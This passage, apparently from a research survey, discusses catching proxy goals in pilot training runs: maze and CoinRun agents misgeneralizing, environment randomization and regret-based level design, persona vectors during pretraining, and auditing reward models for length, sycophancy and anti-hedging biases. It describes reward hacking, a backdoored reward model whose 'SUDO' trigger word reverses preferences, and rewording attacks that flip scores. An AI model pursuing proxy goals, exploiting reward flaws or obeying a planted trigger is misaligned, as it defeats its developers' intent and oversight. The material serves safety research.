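| Episodes | Cost of the simpler policy's extra regret | Cost of the better policy's extra complexity | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
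| 5,000 | 50 | 170 | Simpler |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Level |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | Better |

The switch comes at about 20,000 episodes. If δG is only 0.001, it comes at about 250,000. A pilot stopped after 100,000 episodes would have dropped the proxy in the first case but would still have it in the second, even though a longer full run would drop it.

Since regret is an average over all training levels, a proxy that rarely fails adds little to it. Suppose going to the corner lowers reward by 0.5 whenever the proxy fails. Then δG is 0.01 if the proxy fails in 2% of levels, and 0.001 if it fails in 0.2%. If it never fails, δG is zero and the switch never happens, which fits the result at α = 0.

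The measured complexity rose from stage to stage, as predicted. Across 25 agents trained with α = 0.6, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. These gaps are much larger than the gap of 20 in the example.

However, the theory describes an idealized learner, while real agents learn by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between the two is still an open problem. The formula for n* also leaves out smaller terms, and the learner's starting beliefs can delay or prevent the switch. Another assumption excludes episodes that earn more than the best expected reward by luck, which could happen in a game with random events. The experiments support the predicted order of the stages and the rise in complexity, but they did not test whether the formula correctly predicts when a switch happens.

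The researchers also estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner. In these levels, the second and third policies are both optimal, so they earn the same reward. Yet the estimate often spiked or changed direction when the agent moved from one policy to the other. An internal measure might therefore detect that an agent has dropped a proxy even on levels where its behaviour does not show it. But these estimates were much noisier than the ordinary ones, and a spike does not identify the proxy.

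### Preferences that outlast their training stage

Brown and Young obtained the opposite result by changing an agent's goal halfway through training. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never been trained to reach, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

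Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the scores. A lead of 200 points gives a probability of 76%. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of pairs. This average comes from a larger set of 298 agents, which includes agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

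The figure shows that the agents' preferences were coherent, but not how well someone could predict them before testing the agent, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals instead shared a feature, as with a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent valued red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Apparently, because it already valued red, it had little need to learn the shape.

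An early proxy might block an agent from learning the intended feature in the same way. If early levels teach the agent to approach anything red, later levels with red crosses may teach it little about crosses.

The training levels probably explain the difference from the cheese experiment. In the second stage, the mazes used for these comparisons contained only one object, so an attraction to diamonds never reduced the agent's reward. The mouse, however, lost reward by heading to the corner whenever the cheese was not on the way.

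### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without inspecting its network. The method represents the agent by ten numbers, w, and simulates how each training stage changes them.

An object's value is v = φ · Sw. Here φ lists the object's colour and shape, and the matrix S describes how strongly training on each feature affects the value of that feature and of others. If an agent can reach either of two objects, the predicted probability that it reaches the first is

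e^(v₁) / (1 + e^(v₁) + e^(v₂))

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The simulation adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. It also includes a bonus for randomness, weighted by a constant τ, to reflect that real agents do not always succeed. With a single object in the maze, the direction of change is

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

where v is the goal's value and σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is the probability of reaching it. The expression is zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the goal's value to 1/τ and then stops. If earlier training has already raised it part of the way, less remains to be learned.

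Suppose 1/τ = 2, all features are equally easy to learn, training on one does not affect another, and all values start at zero. Four training histories then give these values:

| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

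In the third row, training on the red diamond first leaves red and diamond at 1 each. The red cross then starts with a value of 1 and needs only 1 more, which red and cross share equally. Diamond stays at 1 because the second stage doesn't involve it. This agent would prefer a blue diamond (value 1) to a blue cross (0.5), although its most recent training was on a cross. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer the blue cross.

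In the fitted model, cross was by far the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Training on one shape could also lower the value of another.

The method used 57 fitted constants shared by all 298 agents and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. A version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate (87.1%), while one that used only the last stage was less accurate (77.3%). Excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object lowered the three figures to 79.0%, 78.6% and 71.7%. Earlier training mattered, but the order of the stages made little difference on average.

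These percentages come from the data used to fit the constants. But the method's error was almost the same for training histories left out of the fitting, so overfitting is not a serious concern.

The method also suggests how to weaken an old preference. When a maze contains a distractor, an object that earns no reward, the formula for the change in w gains a term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. A second training stage with a red cross as the goal and a blue diamond as a distractor should therefore make the agent value blue and diamonds less.

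The method is less practical for a designer because fitting the constants requires training many agents, and the model covers only features the researchers listed in advance. It could still help predict whether a proxy found in a pilot will survive a later training stage, though Brown and Young tested it with only one training algorithm.

### Persona directions during pretraining

Language models acquire many features in pretraining, before reward training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how early some of these features form. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy.

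The researchers studied four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character with the opposite trait. Another language model selected the coherent continuations that fitted the description. The researchers then calculated a persona vector for the trait, which is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. They tested the vector by adding it to the model's activations and measuring how much more strongly the model's answers expressed the trait.

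The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally had a larger effect.

The early vectors were still quite different from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). That is well above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The similarity rose steadily as training continued.

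The content of the traits also shifted. Sadism became more common in the evil continuations early in training, and the sycophantic continuations became less evasive. An inspector who built a detector from an early checkpoint would need to update it for later checkpoints.

Traits also developed at different speeds. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Someone inspecting an early checkpoint would have found the evil trait but missed humour.

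In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors worked from the earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. But evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, so early vectors do not always carry over to the finished model.

A persona vector is also different from a proxy goal, because a model can represent a trait without acting on it. In OLMo-3, steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective after the model was trained on preferences between answers. An early checkpoint may show which features later training can build on, but how much they influence behaviour depends on that training.

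### False alarms and misses

An inspector who relies on an early checkpoint may report a proxy that the full run would drop, like the mouse's attraction to the corner. The inspector may also miss a proxy that the agent has not learned yet, as with the tree-chopping agent that had to become skilled before it became greedy.

A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, after which the designer goes ahead with the full run in an environment that still rewards the proxy. If the designer responds to a false alarm by placing the cheese at random in every level, the full run skips the corner stages and the agent still learns the task. A false alarm does more harm when a new environment takes months to build or the change makes the task much harder.

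The pilot's reward on its training levels can help distinguish a temporary proxy from a lasting one. If that reward is well below what the best policy could earn, the agent may still be able to earn more by abandoning the proxy. If it is already close to the maximum, further training provides little pressure to change, so the proxy is likely to remain. The maximum is rarely known outside a small grid, but the score of a skilled human or a hand-written program could serve as a rough substitute.

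Misses are harder to rule out, because an agent can learn more after its reward curve flattens. The mouse's reward levelled off twice before it learned to go straight to the cheese. Inspecting several checkpoints helps. Spacing them by a constant factor, for example at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 updates, covers a long run with few inspections. Continuing the same schedule into the full run can catch a proxy that appears after the pilot's last checkpoint.

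## Turning a suspect feature into an environment factor to randomize

A designer who keeps finding the same suspect feature in a pilot's checkpoints still has to decide what to change. The full run draws its levels from a generator, which has settings for things like the coin's position or the number of keys, but none for a direction in a network's activations. Getting from the feature to a setting takes six steps:

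1. Describe what activates the feature.
2. State the proxy goal it could serve.
3. Find a generator setting that separates this proxy goal from the true goal.
4. Use the setting to build test levels where the two goals call for different behaviour.
5. Check that the pilot follows the proxy in those levels.
6. Randomize the setting in the full run.

No published study appears to carry out the whole procedure, but most of the steps have precedents. The check in step 5 matters because a network can contain a feature that hardly affects its behaviour. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) illustrates this check with a T-shaped maze whose floor is either grass or sand. One agent trained only on mazes where the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass, while another trained on all four combinations of floor and reward location. Randomly switching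 the reward's location showed that the first agent relied on the floor.

A lower score on test levels does not prove that an agent follows a proxy, because the new levels may be harder. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games. In one, the player's boxer could punch with only one arm. Trained agents' average score fell from 90.9 to 1.9, and human players also did worse.

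One precaution is to make the test levels no harder than the originals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) mostly uses simplified games because a reliable agent should do at least as well on them. Another precaution is to compare the agent with a policy trained without the suspect feature. *ReCCoVER* (2022) attributes a failure to misleading correlations only if a policy trained on fewer features does significantly better in the altered environment.

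### The maze agent's corner

Suppose the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied were a pilot. Its suspect feature is the top-right vector, which was derived by opening a path to the top-right corner of a maze. The proxy goal is to reach that corner. The relevant generator setting is the width n of the top-right square where the generator places the cheese, and n was 5 for this agent. The wall layout already varied from maze to maze, so varying it more would not separate the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of reaching the cheese.

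For test levels, the designer can place the cheese outside the region and keep only the mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. About half of the random mazes in the study qualified, and the agent missed the cheese in 28.6% of those. It reliably found the cheese in its training mazes, so it was not simply bad at mazes. But in some of the misses the agent didn't reach the corner either, so the designer should also count how often it does.

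The test also needs a control, such as mazes with equally long paths to cheese inside the training region. Alavi found that a poor control can produce false alarms. An automatic test for shortcuts in image classifiers flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. The false alarms disappeared once the test used placebo edits as its baseline.

If the pilot fails the test, the designer can widen the region for the full run. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents, with n from 1 to 15. The agents with n = 1 and n = 2 never went for cheese outside the top-right 5x5 area. The others sometimes did, but Mini and colleagues found that all of them were less likely to reach cheese farther from the corner. A moderately larger region would therefore weaken the proxy without removing it, so letting the cheese appear anywhere would be safer.

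The designer also has to decide how many levels to change. If the pilot misses the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes that qualified and finds it in all the others, it fails in about 15% of mazes with randomly placed cheese. If only one training level in ten has randomly placed cheese, the agent loses about 1.5% of its possible reward by heading for the corner. Training might not correct this behavior when the loss is so small.

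### How a proxy can count as near-optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this concern precise. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal R, and let R̃ be the proxy goal. In this notation, the earlier definition of a non-distinguishing level, that every policy best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, becomes

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

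In a C-distinguishing level, at least one such policy instead falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Moving the cheese does not always create a distinguishing level. If walls block every path to the cheese, no policy can earn any true return, so the level provides no evidence against the corner as the goal.

Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled between 0 and 1. Training has limited time, so it may end with any policy whose average return is within some tolerance ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy in every level.

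The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy earns the maximum in non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1% and the tolerance is 2%, the loss is at most 0.01, and the policy counts as near-optimal. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing with C = 0.5, it will lose more than 0.45 on average.

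The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not that this is likely. Policies that seek the cheese are also within the tolerance, and the theorem does not model which kind is easier for the network to learn.

A share above the tolerance does not rule out the proxy either, because the proxy may cost less than 1 per level. The same argument works whenever the share multiplied by the average loss stays within the tolerance:

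| Share of distinguishing levels | Return the proxy loses in each | Average loss | Within a tolerance of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.5 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 3% | 1.0 | 0.030 | No |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.010 | Yes |

A designer can therefore increase the pressure against a proxy by adding more distinguishing levels or by choosing levels where following the proxy loses more reward. When the cheese is just outside the training region, a corner-seeking agent may lose little reward because it may pass the cheese anyway.

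### How many levels to randomize

Designers have to find the necessary share by experiment because they can't look up the tolerance. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin, then measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end of the level.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels reduced this behaviour to about a third of its earlier rate, by one reader's estimate, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. However, agents also died or got stuck more often in levels like those they had trained on. Perhaps the agent learns from a few random coins that running right is not enough, but doesn't get enough practice to learn a better strategy.

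Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in three simple games played on a 13x13 grid. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it usually sits on a dish, so the agent may learn to seek the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. Under domain randomization, their term for training on a fixed random mixture of levels, agents followed the proxy in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, they stopped at about 1%.

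The share also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. The agent received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one. When the researchers cut the dish to a single channel, agents were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. More channels made plain randomization much more likely to fail, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a safe default for other games.

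Longer training should lower the tolerance, and it helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the dish game, agents gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps brought little further improvement. If a setting is easy to randomize and doing so does not make the task much harder, a designer may as well randomize it in every level.

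### Pong after an inspection

The closest published example of using a feature found inside an agent to change its environment comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent whose decisions people can read. It takes a list of objects, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and chooses an action with a decision tree. By inspecting it, they found that an agent could learn to follow the opposing paddle instead of the ball. The opposing paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is.

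An ordinary agent failed to catch the ball when the researchers hid the opposing paddle, although its saliency maps had looked sensible, highlighting both paddles and the ball. They corrected the readable agent by removing the distance between the two paddles from its inputs, without changing the game.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse et al.) turns the opposing paddle's movement into a setting of the game. In the "lazy enemy" version, the paddle stands still after returning the ball. Delfosse and colleagues didn't have the game's source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the game ran. Two memory cells hold the paddle's position, but the game overwrites one at every step, so only changes to the other have an effect. Their program also had to compare successive positions of the ball to determine its direction.

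Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, where random play scored −20.1. New agents trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1. Human players did about as well in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2), so the new version was probably not harder. These results support both the diagnosis and the claim that agents can learn to play without the clue. The experiment did not test the use of a short pilot, because the old and new agents had the same amount of training. The lazy enemy was also a fixed change rather than a randomized one, and we can't tell from these scores how the new agents would do in ordinary Pong.

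### Features that do not translate

The generator may have no setting for the suspect feature. In Pong the researchers could add one by hand, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a tool that may make this easier. The tool links on-screen objects to the parts of the game's memory that control them, and a language model labels the results.

Outside games, changing a feature can be harder than identifying it. Alavi automated a similar loop, called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), for image classifiers. One version suggests possible shortcuts by comparing the images a model gets wrong with those it confidently gets right. The test images were photographs of land birds and water birds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the class.

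With a library of exact edits, the method raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 66.5% to 98.0%. With edits made by a generative model, it reached only 78.9%. Across the benchmarks, only 14–43% of the accepted generated edits changed the background. The method also depends on mistakes, and a CoinRun pilot makes few on ordinary levels, where its proxy works.

A new setting can also produce levels that the agent cannot learn from. Delfosse and colleagues removed the barrels from Donkey Kong, which made the game much easier for people. Agents trained on this version scored 0, the same as random play, apparently because they never reached a reward to learn from.

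Some features respond to several objects, like the CoinRun feature that Hilton's team labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". A designer can vary these objects independently. If a feature might respond to the coin or the end wall, the designer can test levels with both, with each one alone, and with neither. Each added object doubles the number of combinations, but changing only one object at a time can miss proxies if the agent can use one in place of another.

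Alavi showed this using pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that looked for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured shifts in the classifier's confidence found all eight. This suggests recording an agent's action probabilities as well as where it ends up.

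Separating two features can also reveal that nobody has decided which one the agent should follow. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the designer has to choose between colour and shape before they can define a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in them.

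Guessing which features to randomize may hurt performance if the guess misses one. Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into some of the bird photographs but kept the old labels, which is similar to rewarding the wrong behaviour. When the background was randomized but the watermark was not, mislabelling 5% of the training images in this way cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The drop was smaller when both were randomized, since the classifier then had no other shortcut to use.

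### When another proxy takes over

Removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests of a fix can miss this because they check only whether the model still uses the known shortcut.

In the bird photographs, for example, Alavi found that randomizing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after randomizing the background alone, to 85.8% after randomizing the watermark alone, and to 98.2% after randomizing both.

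The losses can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. After randomizing four of the eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, Alavi found that accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

In Alavi's linear model, a designer can leave some shortcuts in place, because predictions are correct for every group if the intended feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 2 and three shortcuts have strengths of 3, 1.5 and 0.3. Randomizing the strongest shortcut leaves a total of 1.8, which is below 2. Randomizing the two weaker ones leaves 3, so predictions are still wrong for some groups. This favours starting with the shortcut that affects the pilot most.

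These results come from image classifiers, and no comparable measurements seem to exist for game agents. Before starting the full run, a cautious designer would train a second pilot in the changed environment, inspect it, and test it on levels that separate out the original suspect feature and the remaining ones.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Regret-based environment design does not require anyone to name the proxy. A program called the adversary chooses training levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is high. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is far away. The adversary therefore selects levels with the cheese far from the corner.

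The aim is to find a policy with the smallest possible regret under the worst distribution of levels:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a distribution of levels and G^R is the expected regret under the true goal. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε under any distribution, including the one it meets after training (Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues). With ε = 0.02, a proxy policy that loses 0.5 in distinguishing levels no longer counts as near-optimal, however rare those levels are in ordinary training. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it can be weaker when the agent sees only part of the level.

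The researchers tested two methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the ordinary generator, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to these levels. To estimate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in a level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or replaced with the highest return the agent had ever earned there.

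In the corner game, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while plain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of these levels, down to 0.001%. The regret-based runs took about twice as long as plain randomization, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 on one GPU in the two cheese games.

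The methods did less well when they had to estimate the best return. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. Agents rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary's regret estimates for those levels were too low. Some training methods also produced agents that failed at particular cheese positions when the researchers tried 122 positions in the same maze.

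Choosing levels simply because the agent earns little in them does not work. When the researchers tried this in the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that no agent could reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels.

Inspection could help most when ordinary training contains no distinguishing levels, as in CoinRun. PLR can replay only levels that the generator has already produced, so it cannot add them. The standard version of ACCEL also failed when the generator produced no such levels, because it could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. When the researchers added an edit that moved the cheese to a random place, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with none from the generator. Someone had to decide that the cheese should move, and finding a suspect feature in a pilot agent could help people choose such an edit.

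Letting an adversary choose the levels would require less of the inspector than designing them by hand. An inspector who cannot tell whether a feature responds to the coin or the wall could let the adversary move both, and training would concentrate on the changes that expose the agent's mistakes. The reward would still have to be correct in the new levels, because an adversary trained to produce high regret could also concentrate on levels where the reward is wrong.

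## Inspecting reward models before policy optimization

A program can check whether a game agent reached the coin, but it can't reliably check whether a language model's answer is helpful. Developers therefore often train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or other models choose the better one, and train the reward model to reproduce those choices. They then train the language model, here called the policy, on the reward model's scores.

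Policy optimization pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model exists before this compute-intensive step starts, so it is a natural thing to inspect early. The full run will use the same model, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether findings carry over from a smaller copy. However, the designer still won't know whether the policy will exploit the flaws that the inspection finds.

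### How a small bias can grow

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability of preferring one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 lower than answer B on quality but 1.0 higher on a feature that responds to length. A's total score is then 0.5 higher, so the reward model prefers A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Without the length feature, the probability is σ(−0.5) = 0.38.

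If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, many scoring rules fit the data about equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more data of the same kind does not settle which rule is right. The coin and the wall in CoinRun pose the same problem.

A probability of 0.62 looks like a mild bias, but optimization can amplify it. Developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of this penalty and π₀ the starting policy, the ideal policy gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

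π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Optimization therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 0.1 and a score difference of 0.5, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving A, the worse one, 99.3% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same reasoning to trace a shift in raters' judgements through the reward model to the policy, but notes that the size of the effect has not been measured in real systems.

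### Comparing answers that differ in one respect

The simplest way to inspect a reward model is to test which answers it prefers, without looking inside it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, using pairs of answers designed to expose particular biases. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a concise correct one and with a wordy correct one. The oldest model favoured wordiness. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

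All five reward models penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user. On questions a model otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to prefer the wrong answer in about 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Fein and colleagues then removed some of these biases with the kind of projection Hilton's team had used to blind the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. In the oldest model, removing a length direction cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had trade-offs, such as less agreement with right ones.

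Such tests find only biases that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more open search, which generates explanations for the scores of 50 answer pairs, filters those explanations with counterfactual tests, and produces six candidate flaws. Sparse autoencoders can also produce candidates from the reward model's activations.

### A score built from sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made sparse features part of the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's middle layer, using only activations at the ends of sentences, where they expected to find more abstract features than at single words. They then discarded the later layers and fed the features directly into the score:

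r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Nothing else contributes to the score, so an inspector can list the features that produced it. The design, called SARM, was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. Training updated the weights and the earlier layers but kept the autoencoder fixed.

Afterwards, GPT-4o labelled the features from passages that activated them. A feature labelled as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.00088. A designer would want these signs, but the labels may not fully describe what the features respond to. One of the three passages shown for a positively weighted "ethical considerations" feature is a stock offer to answer further questions. If the feature responds to polite endings, a policy could earn reward by adding them.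 The calculation feature might likewise reward text that looks like a calculation, even if the calculation is wrong. A designer could check both possibilities by editing answers and recomputing the scores.

To test whether they could control the scores, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while scores for other answers hardly changed. The design did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a larger conventional reward model from another team scored 71.8. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped, though the model did fairly well without them.

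A designer who wants this kind of access has to use SARM as the reward model, since the method doesn't explain an existing one. Zhang and colleagues tested only the reward model and did not report what a policy learned from it.

### Testing safety features through the data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder to reward models they had already trained, on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. To find relevant features among 16,384, they added up each feature's activation over all preferred answers (h⁺) and all rejected answers (h⁻) and computed

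s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values of s. For example, if h⁺ = 30, h⁻ = 10 and C = 10, then s = 20/50 = 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the highest rating.

The features that this step discarded may be more interesting for pilot inspection than those it kept. Shi and colleagues used the step to discard patterns that separate preferred from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, which is close to a definition of a proxy feature. They did not study the discarded features.

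The researchers tested the remaining features by altering the preference data. They used the features to give each pair a safety score, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random, or by the gap between the original reward model's two scores. The smaller of their two models originally scored 92.3 on the safety part of a benchmark and 89.4 on the chat part.

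| How the researchers chose pairs to reverse | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 0.5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| By score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 500 pairs chosen by their features lowered safety by nine points and did not change chat performance, so the features did pick out data that teaches safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores had a smaller effect, raising safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more pairs did not raise it further.

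These tests show that the features can rank training data, but not that the reward model uses them to score answers. To test this, Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature's activation by five. The average score of preferred answers rose by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. The result is clear but covers only one feature and 40 pairs.

Feature labels can mislead here too. One feature in the list of unsafe behaviours is labelled "harmful or unsafe content", but it responds to text about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a move in the video game Dark Souls. The feature may partly mark needless refusals, which a designer would want to know before changing its weight.

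### Features that make scores unstable

A reward model that responds to quality should keep its preference when someone rewords the answers without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes attempts to reverse the preferences of four reward models. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly rephrased the words that most influenced the score until the preference reversed. Another test added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. In a reward model trained on poisoned data, including the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed the preference.

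On a set of harmlessness comparisons, rewording reversed 41% of the preferences that one strong reward model had got right, and adding sentences reversed 36%. A small classifier using sparse features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one using raw activations. But when another language model did the rewording, accuracy with sparse features fell to 72.5%, apparently because the classifier had learned some patterns specific to the first rewriter.

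The researchers tried two repairs. One suppressed the 200 features whose activation had risen most, and the other learned a correction to the score from all the features. As a control, they also suppressed 200 random features. The table shows how many of the reversed preferences each method restored in the poisoned model.

| Preferences restored (%) | Rewording | Added sentences | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
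| Suppressing selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Suppressing random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Learned correction | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

The selected features clearly mattered for the trigger word, but random features worked as well for rewording. The rewording stopped as soon as a preference reversed, so many of these pairs were probably close to a tie, and almost any disturbance could have restored some of the original preferences.

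Suppressing the features linked to rewording in a 4-billion-parameter reward model restored 44% of the reversed preferences but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. The learned correction left that accuracy unchanged but restored only a third of the reversed preferences. A feature that becomes more active under rewording may also help the model score ordinary answers accurately, so a designer should test a repaired reward model on such answers before using it to train a policy. *Preference Instability* leaves monitoring these features during policy optimization to future work.

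### Whether the policy exploits the bias

No published study appears to have found a sparse feature in a reward model, optimized a policy against that model, and then measured whether the policy exploited the feature. Related experiments suggest that policies would fail to exploit many reward model biases.

One reason is that the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer. In the earlier example, optimization raised the odds of the worse answer by a factor of 148. If the starting policy gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the optimized policy still gives it only about 1.5% of the time.

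Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on scores from one of the reward models that had penalized hedging in tests by Fein's team. The policy's expressed confidence stayed at its original level, so this run did not exploit the reward model's bias against hedging.

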